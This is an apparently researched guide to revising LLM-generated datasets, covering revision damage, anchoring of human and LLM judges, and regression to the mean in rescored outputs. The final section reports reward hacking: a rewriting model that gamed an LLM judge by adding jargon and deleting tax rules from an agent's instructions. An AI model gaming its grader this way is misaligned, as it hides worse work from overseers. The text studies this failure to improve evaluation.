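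Models can also fail to use feedback that is correct and clear. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question, with hints from another model that knew the answer. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73% with detailed hints, about 27 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But even the best models finished 15% to 25% below the accuracy that full use of the hints would have allowed. Jiang and colleagues classified the remaining errors in four tests and attributed between 63% and 100% of them to resistance to good feedback. Forbidding models from repeating earlier wrong answers helped but didn't close the gap.

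Their experiment stopped as soon as a model gave the right answer, so revision could never damage a correct answer. A pipeline without an answer key lacks this protection. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) reports that models damaged documents over repeated edits. Deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the damage by weaker models such as GPT-4o, but only 22% to 27% of the damage by Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet, which mostly altered content. A word count can reveal missing text, but finding altered text takes a line-by-line comparison. It is therefore safer to have the reviser return only the replacement passage and let a program insert it.

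Generating a new output makes sense when most of the draft is bad or a better model is available. In *GameAnything* (2026), a study of coding agents that build games, Qwen3.8-Flash scored 50.0 after three rounds of refinement, at $1.90 per task. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 51.4 on its first attempt, for $0.26.

### Revising error markings

When the output is a set of labels, the reviser edits the labels instead of the text. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) studied professional translators who marked errors in machine translations and gave each error a category and severity. A translator then edited an existing set of marks without knowing where it came from. The table shows what happened to the marks on Chinese-English translations, as percentages of the number of earlier marks.

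| Who made the earlier marks | Kept | Changed | Deleted | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same translator | 81% | 8% | 11% | 30% |
| Another translator | 62% | 13% | 25% | 59% |
| An automatic system | 48% | 23% | 29% | 174% |

In every case, translators added more marks than they deleted, so the main benefit seems to have been finding missed errors. The automatic systems had missed the most. In their first attempts, people had marked 2.7 times as many errors as the systems had.

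Riley and colleagues had no definitive list of errors, so they used agreement between separate groups as a stand-in for quality. They measured agreement with an F1 score, which is 1 when two people mark exactly the same characters with the same severity. Two translators' original Chinese-English marks scored 0.306. The score rose to 0.359 when one translator had revised their own marks and the other had revised a third person's. For English-German, it rose from 0.324 to 0.394.

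Agreement is stronger evidence here than usual because the two groups had no members in common and neither saw the other's marks. But translators with the same training may share wrong ideas about what counts as an error. The F1 score also rises when everyone marks more text. Two people who each mark a random 10% of the characters would score about 0.10, and at 13% they would score about 0.13. Revision raised the number of marks by roughly a fifth to a third, so some of the higher agreement may come from that. Riley and colleagues also found that translators ranked pairs of translations the same way more often, with agreement up from 0.526 to 0.566. Extra marks are less likely to explain that increase, so the labels probably improved, though it is unclear by how much.

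They also planted false errors, so the correct answer was known for part of the task. Each was a random span of one or two tokens that no translator had marked, labeled as a major error. Translators left 12.8% of them unchanged in Chinese-English and 24.8% in English-German. The medians were lower, at 8.8% and 13.5%, because a few people kept far more than others, including one who kept 78.8%. This is a clear case of anchoring, and a team could screen its revisers for it with planted marks. Planting real mistranslations as well would show whether the marks that revisers add are correct.

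### Correcting formulas in logic

Logic allows a stricter test of revisions because a program can prove whether two formulas are equivalent. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) reviews parts of two datasets that pair English sentences with logical formulas.

| | FOLIO | MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Items reviewed | 275 | 100 |
| Wrong formula | 117 (42.5%) | 42 (42%) |
| Ambiguous English | 49 (17.8%) | 51 (51%) |
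| Both | 37 (13.5%) | 19 (19%) |

The rate for FOLIO is high partly because 73 of its items are stories of about six sentences, and one bad formula makes the whole story count as wrong. Two reviewers each corrected half the items and then checked the other's half. They disagreed on 9.1% of FOLIO items and 7% of MALLS items about whether the original formula was correct, and discussed those cases until they agreed. They also corrected 17 of the labels that record whether a FOLIO conclusion follows from its story.

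After the corrections, Gemma 4 31B's measured accuracy on FOLIO rose from 50.9% to 74.2%. The reviewers never saw the tested models' answers, so they can't have moved the answer key towards those answers. But the models also received a corrected list of logical symbols, so part of the rise may have come from clearer questions.

Even here, a program can't check whether a formula means the same as the English sentence. More than one formula was defensible for half of the MALLS sentences. Brunello and colleagues marked these as ambiguous, so users can exclude them or accept other readings.

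They then tested a way to save human effort. A model judged each formula right, wrong or uncertain, and rewrote those it didn't accept. The human reviewer would check malformed and uncertain cases first, then those judged wrong, and finally those judged right.

| Method | Share to review for 90% accuracy, FOLIO | Share to review for 90% accuracy, MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Original formulas in random order | 76% | 76% |
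| New formulas from a model in random order | 61% | 29% |
| Refined original formulas, most doubtful first | 20% | 5% |

These figures assume a perfect reviewer who corrects every item they see. If the reviewer fixed only 90% of the wrong formulas, the 76% in the first row would become about 85%, and the other figures would probably rise too. Refining the original formulas also worked better than generating new ones and refining those, although more than 40% of the originals were wrong. When Brunello and colleagues applied the method to 213 formulas known to be correct, it damaged up to 5% of them.

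### Targeted repair against plain retry

*Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared targeted repair with trying again. Small Qwen models wrote questions and answers from contracts, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles, and each answer had a record of its source passage. One check compared the answer's claims with that passage, and another scored the answer's general quality.

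Keeping the passage helped the first check. On a separate benchmark of faithfulness to sources, the largest judge's F1 score was 0.614 with the exact passage, 0.590 with a passage it had to retrieve, and 0.184 when it rated only general quality.

Under plain retry, the model wrote up to five new answers after a failure. Under targeted repair, the pipeline chose a remedy to suit the failure, such as a stricter instruction to stay within the source. With the largest of the three Qwen models, the results were:

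| | Targeted repair | Plain retry |
|---|---|---|
| Samples accepted | 88.5% | 72.2% |
| Rejected samples recovered | 72.7% | 34.6% |
| Planted faults detected | 89.3% | 48.7% |

The last row can't be a fair comparison of the final datasets. About 20% of the samples contained planted faults, but targeted repair rejected only 11.5% of all samples in the end. Even if every rejected sample had contained a planted fault, targeted repair would have rejected fewer than 60% of the faulty samples. The 89.3% probably counts what the checks rejected before any repair. The figure for plain retry fits the final result. Neither figure measures how many of the repaired answers were correct.

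Some of the feedback was also incomplete because it didn't specify what had to stay unchanged. When an answer failed the quality check, the rewriting model received the name of the lowest-scoring criterion, a description of the weakness, and an instruction to improve that criterion. The resulting rewrites made up 1,555 of the 7,114 accepted samples, and each went through the quality check again. They should also go through the source check again, since a rewrite can introduce a new claim.

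Including repaired samples in the training data made little difference to the trained model. With samples from the largest generator, the model's overlap with reference answers was 0.573 without filtering, 0.576 with both checks and 0.559 when the data included repaired samples. With the smallest generator, repair gave the best score for faithfulness to the source, but only by 0.007. The training sets were about the same size with and without repair, so the test did not measure the main advantage of repair, that it led to 53% more accepted samples than the checks alone.

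### When revision works and when to stop

Suppose a share *p* of the outputs sent for revision are already correct. The reviser fixes a faulty output with probability *f* and damages a correct one with probability *d*. One round then changes the share of correct outputs by:

*gain = (1 − p) × f − p × d*

The gain is positive only while *p* is below *f* ÷ (*f* + *d*). *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) derives this rule for repeated rounds of repair, but the rule also explains when a single round does harm.

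The rates in the example below are approximate conversions of results published in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026). In that study, Claude Haiku translated text into logic, and either a language model or a fixed program diagnosed the errors before the repair.

| Dataset and diagnosis | Correct at first | Faulty outputs fixed | Correct outputs damaged | Break-even share |
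|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO, language model | 74% | 49% | 7.7% | 86% |
| FOLIO, program | 74% | 51% | 1.3% | 98% |
| ProverQA-hard, language model | 78% | 18% | 9.4% | 66% |
| ProverQA-hard, program | 78% | 59% | 1.2% | 98% |

On ProverQA-hard, revising with the language model's diagnosis lowers accuracy if more than 66% of the formulas are already correct. The share was 78%, so accuracy fell by about three points. On FOLIO, the same method raised accuracy by seven points. The program's diagnosis helped on both datasets, and on FOLIO almost all of its advantage over the language model's diagnosis came from breaking fewer correct formulas.

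Several changes could make revision work better. In the formula, better selection lowers *p*, evidence and specific feedback raise *f*, and limiting the reviser to the faulty passage lowers *d*. The stricter threshold in the earlier example did harm because it selected poorly. Of the additional outputs it sent to the reviser, 86% were sound, which is above the reviser's break-even point of 83%.

The formula also requires a standard for telling a repair from damage. If two evaluators want opposite changes because they have different standards, they will disagree about which changes are repairs, and neither *f* nor *d* will have a definite value.

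To decide whether to run another round of revision, a team can revise a random sample of the outputs that would be sent back and check both versions of each against outside evidence. It should continue only if fixes clearly outnumber new faults. If 100 revisions contain 12 fixes and 6 new faults, the sample is too small to justify another round, because a difference at least that large would arise about a quarter of the time even if fixes and new faults were equally likely. Wu and colleagues used up to 300 labelled pairs of versions to estimate their rates.

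In a deliberately difficult test on school mathematics problems, Wu and colleagues' stopping method achieved accuracy 60.6 percentage points higher than five fixed rounds of repair, and used 0.72 rounds on average. The gap shows how much harm a bad repairer can do, and it should be smaller in ordinary pipelines. When the checker can barely tell good answers from bad ones, they recommend keeping the old version unless the new one wins by a clear margin.

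A rising pass rate alone does not justify further revision. If the checker is better than chance and its error rates stay the same, the pass rate rises and falls with the share of correct outputs. But revision can introduce wording that the checker wrongly approves, and the pass rate can then rise without more outputs being correct. *Anyprefer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that regenerates each pair of answers until a reward model's score reaches a threshold, so every pair that leaves the loop has a passing score, even if its quality is poor.

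In *Learning from Generalization Patterns*, Song, Razdan and colleagues (2025) regenerated batches that scored below 7 out of 10, up to three times. Removing this quality control lowered the trained model's accuracy by 1.5 points on one test and 0.3 on another, drops that could be noise on tests of about 500 questions.

Most improvement comes in the first few rounds, but the number of useful rounds varies. *Write, Execute, Refine* (2026) describes a model that revised written instructions for AI agents. The agents' success rate rose from 67.3% to 70.7% in the first round and 76.6% in the second, then fell to 75.3% in the third. In *ATLAS* (2026), a system translated compiled programs back into a compiler's internal code, with checks on every attempt. The share that ran correctly rose from 56.9% to 94.5% after five rounds, and two more rounds added half a point. *GIER* (2025) reports that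 on one task, finding relevant sentences in privacy policies, a model found more of them in every round but also selected more irrelevant ones, so a team that tracked only how many relevant sentences it found would have stopped too late.

Revision can still succeed after a weak first round. In *GameAnything*, two models gained only 0.8 and 1.1 points after one round, but 14.8 and 7.6 after three. A team can reasonably allow three to five rounds when each one produces new evidence, such as the result of running a program, and check a sample after each. Without new evidence, even one round of self-revision is hard to justify. The team should save every version so that it can undo a harmful round. It can put outputs that still fail after the last allowed round in a separate file with a note on what remains uncertain, as *HLE-Verified* did with 689 questions.

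## Reviewing without being steered by the draft or the earlier score

A revised output goes back to evaluators for a new score. Suppose the tenancy answer returns with the correct two months' notice, and the evaluator's screen shows "Attempt 2, previous score 4 out of 10". The evaluator may search harder for faults than they would in a first draft, or give a 6 because that seems a fair improvement on a 4. *Anchoring* is the influence of a draft, suggestion or earlier score on a later judgment. It affects people and LLM judges, and it is easy to miss because it often makes evaluators agree more.

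### How agreement rises without new evidence

Suppose two evaluators and a model, each working alone, answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Each evaluator then copies the model's suggested answer on a random share of the items and judges the rest alone.

| Share of items copied | Each evaluator's accuracy | The two evaluators agree | They agree on a wrong answer | An evaluator agrees with the model |
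|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 68% | 4% | 68% |
| 50% | 80% | 76% | 8% | 84% |
| 80% | 80% | 88% | 14% | 94% |

Copying doesn't change how accurate each evaluator is. But if yes and no are equally common, Krippendorff's alpha rises from 0.36 in the top row to 0.77 in the bottom one, and a team that used one evaluator's answers as its reference would think the model was 94% accurate. The same level of agreement is also weaker evidence that an answer is right when the evaluators saw the same suggestion. Evaluators who agree without having seen suggestions are right 94% of the time. With heavy copying, that falls to 84%, and the pair counts as only 1.2 independent votes.

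Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, measured this effect well before language models wrote datasets. They studied parsers, programs that mark which word in a sentence each other word depends on, and in what way. For each of 360 sentences by learners of English, one trained student wrote the annotations from scratch and another corrected them. Two more students each corrected the output of a different parser. None of the correctors knew whether a person or a program had produced what they were correcting. Both parsers were then scored against all three corrected versions:

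| Reference | Turbo parser's accuracy | RBG parser's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected human annotations | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers were equally good when scored against the human reference, but each one won clearly when the reference had started as its own output. A team using that kind of reference to choose between them would have picked whichever parser had written the drafts.

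The corrected parser output was also worse. A fifth student ranked the competing annotations without knowing their origin, and preferred the human-based version in 57% to 64% of disagreements. Most of the loss in quality came from annotations that only one parser had proposed and a corrector had approved, where the student preferred the human-based version 74% to 85% of the time. Where both parsers had proposed the same annotation, the figure was 52% to 58%. Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest that people review the annotations on which several parsers agree and write the rest from scratch. This is a sensible way to save time, but it is riskier with language models, which often make the same mistakes as each other.

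### An experiment with suggested themes

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested language model suggestions on a more subjective task. They recruited 410 online crowdworkers, who produced over 7,000 annotations. In the main experiment, workers marked which of 20 themes applied to each of 200 quotations from group conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the COVID-19 pandemic. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

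A control group worked without suggestions. Three groups saw GPT-4's suggested themes, one as a plain list, one as a list described as coming from AI, and one as answers already highlighted on the form. A fifth group saw a plain list from Llama 3.1 70B. Each person worked in only one group.

| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's F1 score against the people's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
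| Llama's F1 score against the people's labels | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4's suggestions that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's suggestions that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Quotations about "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |
| Average seconds per quotation, GPT-4 groups | 54 | 66–79 |

(The second figures for F1 and for the rare theme come from the groups that saw a plain list.)

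GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its score rose by 0.32 only because the people's labels had moved towards GPT-4's. Highlighting the answers in advance had the strongest effect on unanimity, producing the 38%.

The majority vote probably made the effect larger. Suppose each person would choose a certain theme 30% of the time without help. At least three out of five would then choose it 16% of the time. If each person instead copies a suggestion of that theme half the time and otherwise chooses as before, the individual rate rises to 65% and the majority rate to 76%. Voting normally cancels individual errors, but here it amplifies the suggestion's effect because everyone is biased in the same direction.

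The change would have altered the study's conclusions about New Yorkers. Without suggestions, "basing decisions on data" was the least common personal motive for vaccination decisions, but with suggestions it tied for second place.

Suggestions didn't save time either, although the comparison is slightly unfair because the assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. People with suggestions said they understood the task better and felt more confident, but their failure rate on check questions with clear answers was not significantly different from the control group's. Their confidence is therefore poor evidence of better work.

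The unassisted labels could still be wrong. Without help, crowdworkers agreed only poorly to moderately on these themes, and an annotator scanning a list of 20 can easily overlook one. Some of the 15 extra quotations may have been about data. To find out, new annotators who had seen no suggestions would need to judge each quotation on that one theme. Whichever labels are better, the 0.79 isn't evidence of GPT-4's accuracy, because GPT-4's suggestions influenced the labels it was scored against. Schroeder and colleagues also caution that crowdworkers may be especially easy to influence, and that specialists might reject more suggestions. The effect may also be smaller for questions with one clear answer.

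### Which errors people catch

Reviewers miss many errors in suggested answers, even when the correct answer is clear. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had actually written the suggestions themselves and planted errors in them.

People caught 82% of misspelled numbers, such as those with two digits confused, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the task's definitions, even though the definitions were at the bottom of every screen. One correct suggestion looked wrong to anyone who did not know a particular rule, and only 21% of people handled it correctly.

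The experiment showed suggestions to everyone, so it can't show how many of these mistakes came from anchoring and how many from the difficulty of the rules. It does show that a reviewer who is good at comparing a number with its source may still be bad at applying a definition, so a team that measures only the first skill will overestimate its reviewers.

A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect. Starting with three wrong suggestions rather than three correct ones made no difference either, so early errors did not make people more cautious. People rejected fewer suggestions when they had to type in the correct value than when they could just click "incorrect". They missed more errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for clicking. People who were sceptical of AI in an earlier survey were more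 accurate than enthusiasts because they missed fewer errors, though they also rejected more correct suggestions.

### When suggestions help

Suggestions are most useful for finding things that people overlook. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how the language-learning company Duolingo relabelled short texts in 11 languages according to what they reveal about the speaker, such as age group or diet. The original annotators were nearly always right when they marked an attribute, with a precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels, but they had often found only about half of the cases that the revised labels recorded. A model found some that they had missed, including the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which counts as a sign of a vegetarian speaker.

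The true rate of omissions was probably lower. The team had chosen many texts on which the model and the original annotators disagreed. It had also expanded the guidelines, so some of the "missed" cases may not have counted under the old rules.

Suggestions can also make annotations more varied. *FrameNet* is a database of the situations that words evoke and the roles within them, and one sentence can support several analyses. In *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025), annotators who started from a program's analyses produced more, and more varied, analyses than those who started from scratch. In 65% of the final analyses, they kept part of the program's work and improved it, and they wrote another 17.5% from scratch. They saved little time and followed the guidelines slightly less completely. Variety probably increased because the annotators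 could add analyses to the program's list, whereas a reviewer who must settle on one label can only accept the suggestion or replace it.

The other argument for suggestions is that they save time. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) had two people check a model's labels for the emotions in 40 text fragments. When the researchers hid the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly but the work took about 50% longer, so they showed the labels for the next 160 fragments. That was reasonable on a small budget. But two people and 40 fragments are too few to rule out substantial influence from the model's labels, and anchoring can inflate the agreement that the researchers used to check the method.

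### LLM judges that see an earlier score

Cost is no reason to show an LLM judge an output's history, because leaving it out makes the prompt cheaper. Yet many pipelines include that history by default. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested how it affects the score.

They wrote 20 tasks in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual question answering, and had a model produce one fairly good text for each. Eight other models scored these texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the acceptance threshold. Some scoring prompts gave no history, some described the text as a revision, and some added an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below 4, so it contained no information about the text, but the prompts gave no indication of this. The experiment produced 185,271 valid ratings.

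| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The table compares prompts with the full history against prompts with none. The changes in acceptance for the last two models could easily be chance, as could the last model's change in score. The effect was much weaker for code review (0.05 points on average) than for the other kinds of text (0.28 to 0.34). Judges may therefore be harder to sway when they have something definite to check, though five texts of each kind are too few to be sure.

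The results don't isolate the effect of the earlier score, because the attempt count appeared with it. On one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1's average score was 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt called the text a revision, and 4.36 with the full history. Whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9 made almost no difference. In this case, the judge seems to have marked the text down for having failed before rather than moved its score towards the earlier one.

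The team already has the first score and needs the second to evaluate the new version. In a real pipeline, an output that failed once is more likely to be weak, which gives a judge some reason to let the first score influence the second, but the team then counts the same evidence twice. As a result, good revisions fail, go back for another round, and may come out worse.

Kapetanovic and colleagues found a similar effect on real data, 441 messages that people had sorted into three classes for a compliance system. An older classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it saw only the message, but 11.3% when it also saw the wrong label and the revision history, a 48% drop. On the 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when the researchers showed it a false earlier label.

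Instructions did not reliably remove the history's effect. On one summary, the history lowered GPT-4.1's score by 0.43 points, by 0.63 when the prompt required step-by-step reasoning, and by 0.46 when the prompt included a warning to ignore earlier scores. With the compliance messages, the same warning prevented the loss of accuracy on correctly labelled items, but on mislabelled ones the history still reduced corrections from 29.7% to 22.5%. All these tests used one model, so a different judge might respond better. A team would have to test the warning on its own judge and task, which is more work than deleting the history.

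A team also can't correct for the effect by adding a fixed amount, because other kinds of context push judges in different directions. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026), a model answered questions, read comments from six invented people, and answered again. Six LLM judges rated the new answers with and without seeing the comments. When it saw the comments, Mistral 7B tended to give higher ratings if they were correct and lower ratings if they were wrong. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and two smaller models did the opposite, so averaging a panel's ratings could hide both shifts.

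The surrounding conversation can influence a review even when it concerns other items. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) cites an experiment in which judges gave documents lower relevance scores after seeing highly relevant ones, and another in which the tone of earlier turns shifted 12 models' judgments, most on items the models were uncertain about. Each output should therefore be reviewed in its own new conversation.

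Making a judge write down its evidence first is more promising than asking it to reason. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five small open models compare summaries falsely labeled as written by an LLM or by an older program, then revealed the true labels. Judges that gave a direct verdict changed it 76% to 85% of the time, and judges that worked through a list of criteria changed theirs 76% to 82% of the time. Judges that first had to quote evidence for each criterion, then score only from those fixed notes, changed their verdicts 5% to 22% of the time.

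Most of the comparisons were between two paraphrases of the same summary, where a tie is the right answer. The judges with fixed notes declared far more ties, but a judge that always declared a tie would also look perfectly stable on this test. Fixed notes seem worth trying, but a team should check that the judge can still tell a good output from a bad one.

### Judging first and seeing the suggestion afterwards

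People can make the same separation by recording an answer before they see the suggestion. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. One group saw an AI's assessments from the start, while the other saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis, which they could then change.

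| | AI shown first | Provisional diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among radiologists (kappa) | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Accuracy on all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy where the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy where the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

(The last two rows cover only the findings on which radiologists seldom disagree.)

When people saw the AI's advice first, agreement rose but accuracy hardly changed. Correct advice helped a little and wrong advice hurt a little, although the study was too small to establish either difference.

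The radiologists' responses to a red triangle, which appeared whenever the AI was at least 60% confident that a finding was present, are clearer evidence of anchoring. Those who saw the AI's output first reported 20% of the findings just below that threshold and 48% of those just above it. For those who diagnosed first, the figures were 25% and 40%. The AI's confidence was nearly the same on both sides of the threshold, so the triangle probably explains most of the difference between the groups.

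Diagnosing first took no longer, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But the radiologists who diagnosed first became attached to their own answers, and changed only about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's. The AI alone was 94% accurate, better than either group, so many of the conflicting answers they kept were probably wrong. Judging first makes a reviewer's initial answer independent of the suggestion, but that reviewer is not well placed to settle a conflict between the two.

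In Gao and colleagues' study, annotators labelled each text before seeing any model output. A senior expert then audited a random sample, along with selected disagreements between the annotator and the model, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. Under this rule, the model's suggestion couldn't replace the annotator's label just because it was plausible.

Each language had only one annotator, so the team couldn't measure agreement between people. The guidelines also drew on patterns that GPT-4o had found in the data, so it may have influenced the annotators through the rules even though they never saw its labels.

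### A procedure for the second review

A *fresh evaluator* is one who took no part in selecting or revising an output and has seen no earlier score or draft of it. A team can organise its second review around such evaluators:

1. Give the fresh evaluator only the question, the output and the guidelines. Remove scores, attempt numbers, comments, tracked changes and the name of the model. Mix revised outputs with first drafts, so that the batch itself doesn't reveal which is which.
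2. Record the score and the evidence for it.
3. Show the evaluator any suggestion or earlier comment, and record a second answer with a reason for any change. Keep both answers.
4. Send remaining conflicts to another fresh evaluator, who also judges before seeing the suggestion.

Someone who has seen the complaint still has to check that the reviser fixed the reported fault, but this check should be separate from scoring the revised answer. In the tenancy example, one reviewer compares the new notice period with the contract, while a fresh evaluator scores the whole answer without knowing that the notice period had been wrong.

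Planted errors show whether reviewers are checking. Individuals can differ enormously, as the false error marks given to translators showed, so the team needs results for each person. Ten planted errors per reviewer are enough to spot a serious problem. A reviewer who misses 10% of errors would miss four or more of the ten only about 1% of the time, while one who misses half would do so 83% of the time. The planted errors should include difficult ones. If Beck and colleagues had planted only misspelled numbers, their reviewers would have seemed to catch four errors in five.

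LLM judges need the same test, on correct answers as well as wrong ones. Guerra and colleagues found that four small judges rated known correct answers at 4 or 5 out of 5 only 73% of the time. With an acceptance threshold of 4, the judges would have sent back more than a quarter of the correct answers. When the prompt included the right answer, the rate rose to 97.5%. Unlike an old score, a reference answer shown to the judge before scoring is evidence about whether the output is correct.

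Finally, the team should have people label a random subset of the items without suggestions, and measure the model's accuracy only on that subset. If unassisted work takes 50% longer, doing a fifth of the items this way adds 10% to the total time. If the subset is large enough, it also shows whether suggestions have changed how common each label is. In the vaccination study, 200 unassisted quotations were enough to reveal the jump from 4 occurrences to 19. With 50, the expected counts would have been about one without suggestions and five with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

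## Measuring whether revision improved the data

The difference in average score between the outputs a pipeline sends back for revision and their revised versions usually overstates the improvement. This is because the pipeline chose these outputs for their low scores and stopped revising each one once the same judge gave it a high score.

### Low scores rise when nothing changes

Suppose true quality in a batch averages 4.0 on a five-point scale, and half of the variance in observed scores is noise. An output that scores 3.0 may be weak, or it may be an average output that had bad luck. Its expected score on a new, independent rating lies between those two possibilities:

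*expected new score = average + (1 − noise share of variance) × (first score − average)*

Here the expected score on a second rating is 4.0 + 0.5 × (3.0 − 4.0) = 3.5, so the output gains half a point on average even if nobody revises it. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Medical researchers have to allow for it because people tend to seek treatment when their symptoms are at their worst. Many will soon feel better even if the treatment does nothing, as *The need to control for regression to the mean* explains.

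Regression to the mean also raises the pass rate. Suppose the acceptance threshold is also 4.0, and both quality and noise follow a normal distribution. Half of the outputs then fail the first rating. The table shows how many of those would pass if the judge rated the same text again.

| Extra ratings of the unchanged text | Failed outputs that pass at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
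| 3 | 60% |
| 5 | 71% |

A pipeline with three rounds of revision could therefore appear to rescue 60% of its failed outputs even if the reviser changed nothing.

Accepted outputs have the opposite bias. If quality and noise each have a standard deviation of 0.5, the accepted half averages 4.56 at first but would average 4.28 on a second rating, and a third of these outputs would fail it. But most pipelines rescore only the failed half. Its average rises from 3.44 to 3.72, which raises the reported average for the whole batch from 4.00 to 4.14 even though no text has changed.

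*LLM-REVal* (2025) describes a simulation of academic peer review in which LLM reviewers scored revised versions of 57 papers they had previously rejected. The average score rose from 5.66 to 6.02 for papers by people and from 5.79 to 6.09 for papers by LLMs. Both increases were statistically significant, but a significance test can't distinguish the effect of revision from regression to the mean, because the papers were selected for their low first scores.

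### A judge that always gives the same score

Some judges give nearly the same score every time they see the same text. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a test in which an LLM judge scored each of 30 replies five times. The standard deviation of a reply's scores averaged 1.01 at a temperature of 1, which allows a lot of randomness, and 0.07 at a temperature of 0.

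Regression to the mean can still occur with such a judge, even though an unchanged text that scored 3.0 will score 3.0 again. The judge's errors now depend on the wording. For example, it may mark a reply down for an opening phrase that people find harmless. Outputs with low scores will therefore still include a disproportionate number that the judge undervalued.

Any edit then redraws the error, even if the new wording is no better. If the new error is unrelated to the old one, the text that scored 3.0 should again score 3.5 on average. If half of the old error carries over, it should score 3.25 on average. The improvement looks especially convincing because the team can check that unchanged texts keep their scores, and may credit the whole increase to the reviser.

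*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested how four judges responded to neutral edits. On ten replies from FORTRESS, a benchmark about the misuse of AI, the judges gave the expected verdict 83% of the time for exact copies but only 58% of the time for paraphrases. On HarmBench, another safety benchmark, they did about as well on paraphrases (72%) as on copies (68%). The samples are tiny, but the results suggest that a neutral edit can change a judge's verdict and that the size of the effect depends on the task. The judges did worst on school essays scored from 1 to 6. They matched the expected score only 38% of the time on exact copies and 35% to 53% of the time after changes in layout, so layout may not have caused the poor results.

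A repeatable score can also be a poor measure of quality. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small judges' scores correlated with human ratings at only 0.275 and 0.340.

### Revising until the judge passes the text

Regression to the mean can produce false gains without any effort from the reviser. The second source of false gains is a reviser that learns what the judge rewards. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) studied this in essays that a model revised using its own feedback, and defined *reward hacking* as a significant gap between the evaluator's scores and human scores.

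Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a company's document-review system in which one model repeatedly rewrote the instructions for an AI agent that checked contracts. The system kept rewrites that scored better. An LLM judge compared the agent's explanation of each problem with a human reviewer's, and favoured explanations that used certain technical terms. The rewriting model exploited this by adding an instruction to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but Wahi reports that the agent became no better at finding problems.

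The two percentages are less precise than they look. The tests that scored explanations had at most 19 cases each, and no single total that small can produce both percentages, so they probably cover different sets of cases. Wahi also gives no figures to show that the agent's ability stayed the same. Still, the new instructions support that claim, since they added vocabulary and nothing that would help the agent read a contract.

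In another case, a data-loading bug had labelled some faulty contracts as compliant. The agent correctly reported that they lacked required tax clauses, and the judge counted this as a mistake. The rewriting model then deleted the tax rules from the instructions, which improved the score but made the agent worse at its job. Wahi concludes that an optimiser moves towards whatever its grader accepts, most of all where the grader is wrong, because points are easiest to gain there.

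Wahi's system rewrote instructions that affect every output, whereas a revision pipeline usually rewrites one output at a time. But a reviser that reads the judge's objections and tries again is under similar pressure to satisfy the judge. Wahi acknowledges that the system's safeguards carry the same risk. Another LLM reviewed each proposed change and allowed up to three attempts, so a change it accepted on the third attempt might have been better or might only have suited that reviewer.

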